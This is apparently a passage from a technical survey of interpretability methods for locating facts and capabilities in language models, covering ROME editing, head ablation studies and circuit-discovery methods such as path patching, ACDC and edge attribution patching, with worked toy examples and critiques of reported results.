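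To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the activations at the last subject token over 50 short random introductions, which gives a key **k**\*. It then searches for an output **v**\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new output:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (**v**\* − W**k**\*) / ((C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including it makes the edit interfere less with other stored facts.

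A toy block with two neurons and one output shows how the edit works. Let W = (3, 1) and **k**\* = (2, 1), so the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and suppose the new fact needs an output of 12. If C is the identity matrix, Λ = (12 − 7) / (2² + 1²) = 1, and the new weights are (3, 1) + (2, 1) = (5, 2). The output is now 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12. The output for a subject with the key (1, −2), at right angles to **k**\*, is 1 before and after the edit. The output for a subject with the more similar key (2, 0) rises from 6 to 10, so the edit also changes what the model outputs about that subject.

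Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one for 100.0 per cent of edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. With the knowledge-neuron edit of Dai and colleagues, the model preferred the new answer in only 28.7 per cent of cases, up from 22.2 per cent before editing.

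Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to the layer where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took this agreement as evidence that the facts are stored there.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it also holds for each fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They compared two scores:

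rewrite score = (P′(new) − P(new)) / (1 − P(new))

tracing score = (P(true, restored) − P(true, corrupted)) / (P(true, clean) − P(true, corrupted))

Here P′ is the probability after the edit, and "new" is the false answer the edit is meant to insert. In their example about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one place raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.6, the tracing score there would be 0.599 / 0.922, or 65 per cent. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, so even a sharp peak in the score would not identify a single layer.

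If facts are easiest to edit where tracing finds them, the tracing score and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues used a regression to predict the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 per cent.

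An invented example with three facts shows how this can be true even though the averages agree:

| Fact | Tracing score, layer 6 | Tracing score, layer 17 | Rewrite score, layer 6 | Rewrite score, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Layer 6 has the best average on both scores. But an engineer who chose a layer by tracing fact C would edit layer 17, which is slightly worse than always editing layer 6.

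The 94.7 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance presumably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. If this were the only experiment, a defender of tracing could reasonably reply that ROME works too well at almost every layer for the choice of layer to matter.

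The additional experiments make that defence harder to sustain. Hase and colleagues used three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move. Besides inserting a false fact, they tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and restoring the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy. In these settings the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent. It added only 3 per cent in one of the better cases, fine-tuning the model to give the true answer when the subject is noisy, which closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

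The study shows that tracing a fact does not identify which MLP layer to edit. It also weakens the argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored, since ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

Tracing may still be right about where information travels during a normal run. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough addition at layer 6 might outweigh a fact that the model normally retrieves at layer 17. In the terms introduced earlier, the fact has a causal location and many editable ones. The experiments tested two models of at most 6 billion weights on short English prompts about facts, so they can't show whether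 capabilities behave the same way.

Researchers can now use ROME without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing a model's moral judgements, applied it at an editing toolkit's default layer. Hase and colleagues' results support using a fixed layer for facts, but it is less clear whether a default chosen for facts also suits moral judgements.

### Removing heads in random groups

The simplest way to test an attention head's role in a capability is to zero the head at every token position and measure the change in the model's benchmark score. Testing every head in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 1,024 runs of the benchmark. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead remove random groups of heads and work out each head's effect from the combined results. They use compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique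 for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero. Their method needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a greedy search that picks heads one by one.

For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, they made 100 evaluations on 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Each evaluation removed about 20 heads. They balanced the groups so that every head was missing about equally often, in this case about twice. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, by choosing the values of β₀ and *x* that minimise

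(1/2M) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

M is the number of evaluations, and yᵢ is the accuracy in evaluation i. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was removed in evaluation i and 0 otherwise. β₀ is the estimated accuracy with every head in place, and xⱼ is the estimated change from removing head j. Bair and colleagues select the five heads with the most negative xⱼ.

Here is an invented case with six heads and only five evaluations:

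| Evaluation | Heads removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 80 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 70 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80 |

Evaluation 4 shows no loss, so the simplest reading is that heads 3, 5 and 6 don't matter. Among the remaining heads, the loss is 40 points for heads 1 and 2 together, 10 for heads 1 and 4, and 50 for heads 2 and 4. The only solution is a loss of 0 for head 1, 40 for head 2 and 10 for head 4.

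Other solutions also fit every row exactly. For example, removing heads 1, 4 and 6 could lower accuracy by 10 points each, removing head 2 could lower it by 30, and removing head 5 could raise it by 10. The absolute values of these effects sum to 70, compared with 50 for the simpler solution, so the L1 penalty rules this one out. The penalty also shrinks the estimates. With λ = 0.01, the value Bair and colleagues used, and accuracies written as fractions, the Lasso gives −36.4 points for head 2, −6.4 for head 4 and exactly zero for the others, so the ranking is still correct.

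The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. If all six heads in the example mattered, five evaluations could not separate their effects. It also assumes additivity, meaning that removing several heads lowers performance by roughly the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Bair and colleagues assume additivity only for the few important heads, and treat all interactions as noise.

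Additivity fails when one head can take over from another. Suppose heads 3 and 6 do the same job, so performance drops sharply only when both are removed. In the toy case, evaluation 4 removes both, and the regression would wrongly divide the drop among individual heads. In the real experiment, the regression would probably miss the pair, because each evaluation removes only 2 per cent of heads. The chance of removing both is about 0.04 per cent in one evaluation and about 4 per cent over 100. The method is therefore best suited to finding heads that have no substitute.

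### What happens when five heads are missing

Bair and colleagues selected five heads, removed them, and ran the full benchmarks. They report averages over three random seeds. All of the models are instruction-tuned. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K before | Change | MBPP before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | −40.6 | 58.4 | −11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | −40.8 | 46.2 | −10.4 |
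| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | −22.8 | 32.2 | −6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | −23.3 | 36.0 | −36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | −60.5 | 37.6 | −34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | −31.7 | 53.6 | −49.0 |

Removing the maths heads lowered the average over four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points, and removing the code heads lowered it by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, so the choice of heads matters. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero still lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, so the drop isn't mainly a side effect of setting them to zero.

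The maths result for Llama 3.1 8B is the most convincing. Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues had found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate set of plain arithmetic problems, so the heads are not specific to word problems or long written answers. In one run, a single head accounted for 28.1 points on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified two of the selected heads in their study of arithmetic, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't pick out the numbers will fail at most maths problems, even if the rest of its arithmetic works well.

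Code seems to be less concentrated in that model. Even removing the five heads that the greedy search found lowered the score by only 20 points. The Qwen models lost much more on code, but some of their starting scores are strange. Before any heads were removed, the 14B model did worse than the 3B model on both benchmarks. It is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so some of its answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. If so, the heads in that model may partly support answering in the format that the scoring software requires.

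Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, but the maths results don't clearly support this. Qwen 2.5 14B lost fewer points than the 7B and 3B versions. Llama 3.2 1B lost 69 per cent of its original score, compared with 62 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 52 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also tested whether models could still rhyme and swear. The swearing test counts the swear words in a model's replies to 12 prompts. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B cut the count by 80 per cent. This is weak evidence with so few prompts, especially since they had already used about half of them to find the heads. The count would also fall if the model could still swear but had become more likely to refuse.

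Bair and colleagues describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the models did poorly. They give no numbers. The poor performance is unsurprising, because a model without most of its attention heads may be unable to process the question. A fairer test of sufficiency would hold the other heads at their average outputs, as Nikankin and colleagues did with neurons.

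### Heads that many tasks need

Bair and colleagues found that removing certain heads damaged nearly all of a model's capabilities, and they call these universal heads. Llama 3.1 8B has three, all in the first two layers. Removing one of them, head 29 in layer 1 (counting from zero), reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 to 1.2 per cent and made the model fail every coding problem. On maths questions, the model repeated a sentence from its own working, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking prime numbers.

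Like the keystone neurons of Ji and colleagues, these heads can turn up in a search for almost any capability, so Bair and colleagues filtered them out before reporting the task-specific results. This is sensible, but it means that the losses on general benchmarks are small partly because of the filter, and that the search alone does not guarantee that the heads it finds are specific to the task.

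Whether a head appears specific to maths can depend on the control benchmark. Removing head 31 in layer 1 reduced plain arithmetic accuracy to zero and lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, by 47.8 points. But the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who used only MMLU as a control would have concluded that this was a maths head.

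In two small Llama models, a single attention head seemed to hold knowledge but probably handles a question format. Bair and colleagues searched for heads involved in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one head lowered the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4 per cent and the MMLU score from 60.4 to 23.7 per cent, both close to chance. GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The researchers found a similar head in Llama 3.2 1B but none in Llama 3.1 8B.

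Removing this head lowered accuracy on MMLU as well as WMDP, which suggests that the model had lost a mechanism for answering this kind of multiple-choice question rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. A developer who looked only at WMDP might think the model had become safe. The model might still reveal that knowledge when asked in ordinary prose, although Bair and colleagues did not report such a test. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, stayed the same, perhaps because software often scores that benchmark by the text of the answers and MMLU by their letters.

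### Heads whose removal helps

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads that a model does better without, unlike the important heads discussed so far, which a model needs. They removed each head in turn, picked the ten whose removal seemed to help most, and tested all 175 combinations of one, two or three of them. They chose the best set using one group of questions and measured its effect on another, so a set that won the search by luck would be unlikely to do well in the final test.

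The largest gain was in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Removing at most three of its 576 heads raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 68.0 to 74.3 per cent on arithmetic and from 47.8 to 53.0 per cent on MBPP. The other nine combinations of model and task improved by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Some of these gains, such as SmolLM3's eight extra problems out of 500 on MBPP, are small enough to be due to chance. But all twelve combinations improved, which would be unlikely if removing the selected heads had no effect.

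Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a simplified attention model that learns two tasks at once. Suppose the best weight for a certain feature is 0 for task A and 2 for task B. If both tasks count equally, training settles on a weight of 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. If one head carries this feature and nothing else the tasks need, removing the head sets the weight to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

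They prove that training alone can produce such a head. In their model with three heads and three features, each feature ends up concentrated in a random head. The probability that the conflicting feature has a head to itself is ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. The proof depends on a very simple architecture, so it does not establish that the same thing happened in SmolLM3. They also leave open how much the chosen sets would change if the search used different questions.

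The effect of a head therefore has a sign as well as a size. Selecting heads by the size of their effect alone would mix those that support arithmetic with those that interfere with it. The absolute value in the neuron-selection rule of Huang and colleagues causes the same problem. A head with no overall effect could still help with 50 questions and spoil 50 others. Nguyen and colleagues count the questions that a model gets wrong only after the removal, but they use this count only to break ties between sets with the same gain.

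### From heads to single dimensions

A head is still a large unit, so a result about a head may come from a smaller part of it. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the simple skill of finding and copying an answer. They gave a model a record containing a website's name and IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and asked for one of the two.

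In each of five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the researchers removed every candidate head in turn and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They then patched the most important heads between prompts. They kept only heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt answers to control questions, such as a simple sum or what "IP" stands for. After a further check for heads that merely reacted to networking vocabulary, one to nine heads remained in each model.

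Kadir and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one dimension of a head's output, rather than a hidden unit in an MLP block. They removed these dimensions one by one to find the most important. Finally, they trained two classifiers to detect whether a model was retrieving network information, one on the full outputs of the selected heads and the other on the single best dimension. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, on prompts like those used in training and on new records from CAIDA, an organisation that measures the internet.

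| Model | Heads kept | Heads, original data | One dimension, original data | Heads, new data | One dimension, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.463 |

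On the original data, a single dimension did as well as the selected heads in three models and nearly as well in a fourth. In Qwen3-8B, it did no better than dimensions chosen at random. On the new data, the single dimensions did much worse in every model except Gemma 4 E4B. In Qwen3.5-9B, the score fell below 0.5, and reversing the classifier's answers would give 0.715, so the dimension still carried some information but its relationship to the task had reversed.

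These results show what a classifier can read from a head, but not what the head does. The comparison between a single head and a single dimension is also uneven, because the head in Qwen3-8B gives the classifier 128 numbers and the dimension gives it one. Testing five or ten dimensions on the new data would help show how far the signal can be narrowed down.

The heads' high scores also warrant some caution, because the examples without network information in the new data were trivia questions with no record in the prompt, so a classifier could do well just by detecting a record. Both Gemma classifiers were also sensitive to the wording of the question, and flagged requests for an IP address even when there was no record to retrieve it from. In a small test with more natural prompts, the classifiers for the five models together identified all 25 positive cases but correctly rejected only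 12 of 25 negative ones.

A second search, which removed heads cumulatively, found other sets that were just as damaging to remove, yet they shared only three to five heads with the 20 shortlisted by the main search. "Heads in every model" therefore means that each model has a small set of such heads, and other sets may do equally well.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect single dimensions of a head to be less reliable than MLP neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but a standard attention head has no such function between the value weights, which produce the head's output dimensions, and the output weights, which take them as input. Rotating these dimensions and adjusting both sets of weights to match would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. A 45-degree rotation would turn a signal of (1, 0), held entirely in one dimension, into about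 (0.71, 0.71), so the same head would appear to spread the signal evenly over two "neurons".

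## Tracing circuits of connected components

Circuit methods search for the connections between components as well as the components themselves, because a list of important components doesn't show how they work together. For example, one head may matter because it writes the answer into the residual stream, and another because its output determines which token the first head copies from.

### The computational graph

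Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output and the model's components, usually attention heads and whole MLP blocks. An edge runs from a node to any later node that takes its output as input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that each component in a typical transformer receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so it has an edge from every earlier component. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them.

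GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges by this count. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,058 nodes and 543,281 edges. Many researchers also give each head separate query, key and value inputs, which raises the edge count for GPT-2 small to 32,491. The query and key determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies.

A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes and edges that researchers think produces a behaviour. To test it, they leave the circuit intact, replace all other activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and check whether the behaviour remains.

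A small network that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use as an example shows what edges add. It has two components, f₀ and f₁:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it. For x = 1, the output is 3 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 12. An experimenter can replace f₀'s output with its value at x = 0, either everywhere or on only one edge.

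| Where f₀'s output is replaced | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 4 | 8 |
| Only in the input to f₁ | 6 | 6 |
| Only in the final sum | 10 | 2 |

Ordinary ablation gives f₀ an effect of 8. The edge tests add that 6 of the 8 pass through f₁.

A path is a complete route from input to output. This network has four paths, but GPT-2 small has 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, so automated methods usually search edge by edge.

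### Indirect object identification

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts to probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

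Path patching revealed the circuit. The experimenter chooses a sender head and a receiver, then runs the model on the original sentence but, only on the direct route between them, replaces the sender's output with its output on a similar sentence that has three unrelated names. The model computes everything after the receiver as usual. If the logit difference falls, the receiver depends on what the sender normally supplies.

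Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output:

1. With the output as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect. These "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.
2. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. They make the name movers attend less to "John".
3. With the values of those four heads as the receiver, four earlier heads stood out. These detect that "John" has already appeared.

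So the model finds the repeated name, directs attention away from it and copies the other name. The complete circuit has 26 heads. Ablating heads one at a time could have shown that many of them matter, but not the order of these steps.

If this explanation is right and the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" should make it predict the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

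When Wang and colleagues ran the 26 heads with the other heads fixed at their average outputs, the logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's. This is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads.

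A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer came within 0.10 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. This measure therefore favors the less complete circuit. Even the larger circuit seems incomplete, since removing certain heads from both it and the model made their logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09.

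Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient for a task. The usual test covers only sufficiency, so researchers have to ablate the circuit in a separate experiment to test necessity.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths and used it to test a well-known account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for instance, GPT-2 gives "athan" a high probability. In the standard account, an early head labels each token with the one before it, and a later head uses the labels to find what followed "N" last time. In a small two-layer model, these paths explained only 28.2 per cent of the later heads' effect. Adding paths through early heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6 per cent, which shows that an account can identify the right heads and still leave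 out about half of how they interact.

### Pruning edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, short for Automated Circuit Discovery, which runs the patching experiments automatically. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge it does the following:

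1. It replaces the activation on the edge with a corrupted value, such as zero or the activation from another prompt.
2. It runs the model and measures how much the output has changed. The measure is often the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
3. If the change is below a threshold τ, it deletes the edge for the rest of the search. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so the circuit's size is partly the researcher's choice.

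The order of the tests can also affect which edges ACDC keeps, which is one reason repeated searches can end in different circuits. Suppose that either of two edges, A and B, is enough for a logit difference of 3, and that removing both reduces it to 0. If ACDC tests A first, the logit difference stays at 3, so ACDC deletes A. Removing B would then reduce the difference to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Both circuits are sufficient but incomplete.

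The original ACDC paper reports that the method recovered most of the circuit in comparisons with earlier manual work, and all of it only in toy models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes a stronger claim, that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, including the one for indirect objects. Matching a manually identified circuit is also an imperfect standard, because that circuit may be incomplete.

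### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching every edge from one run on the original prompt, one run on the corrupted prompt and one gradient computation. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂v

Here u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and m is the metric, such as a logit difference. The gradient ∂m/∂v, computed on the original prompt, is how fast m changes as the receiver's input v changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the sender's output changes from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.7.

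This first-order estimate extends the slope at the original prompt in a straight line. It fails when a function is saturated, or nearly flat. Suppose m = tanh(a), which levels off near 1, and patching an edge lowers a from 3 to 0.

| Method | Change in m |
|---|---|
| Actually patching the edge | −0.995 |
| EAP, using the slope at a = 3 | −0.030 |
| Average slope at 5 points | −0.70 |
| Average slope at 10 points | −0.85 |

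EAP misses almost the entire effect. It can also overestimate an effect. If a is 0 on the original prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, EAP predicts an increase of 3, about three times the true increase of 0.995.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory blog post, reports overestimates of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. It ranks neurons by the change in activation times the gradient. The effects predicted this way were accurate for interventions on a few neurons but too large for interventions on many. The ranking was still useful, since patching the top 100 neurons shifted the target logit difference by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons.

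The last two rows of the table use the idea behind EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in n steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/n) × Σᵢ (∂m/∂v at step i)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) points out that this formula, which multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, is accurate only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate. Suppose an activation rises by 3 during the first half of the steps, while the gradient is 1, and stays constant during the second half, while the gradient is 0. The correct total is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, but EAP-IG gives 3 × ½ = 1.5.

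The extra computation doesn't always improve the results. Arora and colleagues quote scores for Llama 3.1 from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for circuit-finding methods. The average error was 0.08 for EAP, 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.45 for a version of EAP that selects nodes instead of edges.

### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used ACDC to find circuits for facts and other associations in GPT-2 medium. Some papers that compare localisation methods call a circuit of this kind a parameter chain. Yao and colleagues set each edge to zero and scored it by

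score = log P(answer, before removing the edge) − log P(answer, after removing the edge)

An edge was deleted if its score was below the threshold. An edge scores 0.22 if removing it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.40, and −0.18 if removing it raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

For the prompt "The official language of France is", one attention head in layer 14 moves information from "France" to the last token, and another attends to the relation word, "language". The MLP block in layer 17 combines their outputs with others, and "French" becomes the leading candidate.

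Yao and colleagues built a circuit for each of 14 relations and tested it by running it alone on separate test facts. They call this test completeness, although most researchers would call it faithfulness. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

| Relation | Edges in the circuit | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and language | 329 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
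| Name and birthplace | 276 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Country and capital | 451 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 433 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | 334 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero. On the facts used to build the circuits, the whole model averaged 0.98 and the circuits averaged 0.73.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes beat the model because they exclude noise from other components, but the scoring rule could also be responsible. It gives negative scores to edges that make the right answer less likely, so ACDC deletes them when the threshold is positive. This favours circuits that answer correctly over circuits that behave like the model. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the model's behaviour on languages would score about 0.16, not 0.75.

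Counting the top ten tokens is also lenient, because a circuit that listed ten common languages for every country could score well without linking any country to its language. The comparison with random circuits doesn't rule this out, since a model with most of its edges set to zero at random may not produce languages at all. A stricter test would check whether the circuit ranks the correct language above the others.

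In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues later tracked knowledge circuits through continued pretraining. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) used knowledge circuits to study hallucinations.

A relation such as "country and language" is much narrower than a capability. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks were formal, such as grammar, and half were functional, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for different formal tasks shared few components and connections, yet each did better on the other formal tasks than on functional ones. So a circuit found with one dataset may be only one of several that can support related skills, and comparing lists of connections can make those skills look more separate than they are.

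### From edges to weights

Researchers usually find circuits in activations, although the name "parameter chain" suggests a set of weights. An edge is a route for information and has no weights of its own, so a circuit's share of the edges can be very different from its share of the weights.

GPT-2 medium has 80,965 edges if each head has a single input. A chain from the input through all 24 MLP blocks to the output has 25 of these edges, or 0.03 per cent, but those blocks contain 57 per cent of the model's weights.

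The circuit for indirect objects has several sizes too, depending on the counting rule:

| What is counted | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|
| Pairs of a head and a token position | 1.1% |
| Heads | 18% (26 of 144) |
| Weights in those heads, as a share of the model | 4% |
| All weights still in use when the circuit runs | 81% |

The last figure is so high because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. They left every MLP block working, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

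A comparison with neuron or layer methods therefore needs a stated rule for converting a circuit's edges into weights. One option is to count all the weights of every node with at least one edge in the circuit, and to list separately any components that the experiment never ablated. The rule matters even more if the next step is fine-tuning, because changing a head's output weights changes what it sends along all its edges, including those the search deleted.

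### Circuits of single neurons

Using whole MLP blocks as nodes keeps the graph manageable, but each block in Llama 3.1 8B holds 2.2 per cent of the model's weights. Many researchers avoided single neurons because they expected the resulting circuits to be too large to study. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* argues that they would be, because an interpretable feature typically combines a great many neurons.

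Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on matching a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence templates, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to produce nearly the full logit difference when all other neurons were held at their average activations. Removing those 200 almost eliminated the difference, so the results support both the sufficiency and the necessity of these neurons for the task.

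The size of a circuit depends heavily on where in the MLP block the researcher measures. Earlier studies often used the block's output, which is added to the residual stream, and circuits made from single dimensions of this output were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons. Arora and colleagues think this is because the output, unlike the neurons, has no preferred axes.

The other improvement was their scoring method, RelP, which needs one gradient computation, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as straight lines. For an activation function, it uses the slope of the line from zero to the current value instead of the local slope. In the tanh example, this slope is 0.995 / 3 = 0.332, so the estimated effect of lowering a from 3 to 0 is −0.995, which is exactly right.

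Llama's neurons also multiply two numbers, and RelP halves the gradient at that step to avoid double counting. Without the halving, if a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, each factor times its gradient is 6, so the two contributions add up to 12 even though the product is 6.

RelP treats attention patterns as fixed, so in principle it misses any component that works by changing where a head attends, as several heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do. It still matched the best methods on indirect object identification in Llama 3.1.

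Two hundred neurons have at most 2.5 million weights, fewer than two attention heads have. The number may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position where it matters. But all the nodes in this test were MLP neurons, so the attention heads presumably stayed intact. The task is also narrow, with sentences built from four templates. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of many layers.

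A circuit can be sparse in neurons and still have far too many connections for a person to follow. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so Arora and colleagues considered only the edges (up to 500,000) among the top 1,000 neurons. They needed about 100,000 edges to retain over 80 per cent of the logit difference. They describe this as 10 per cent of the candidates, but it is 20 per cent of 500,000.

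Their most readable example took a lot of manual selection. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, so a sensible description does not guarantee a causal role. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

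These results make single neurons a reasonable first choice for locating the MLP part of a capability, especially when the aim is to select few weights. Attention heads are still the more natural unit for describing how information moves between tokens, and the circuit for identifying indirect objects would be hard to describe without them. Researchers can combine neurons and heads in one graph, but they would still have to handle its many edges.

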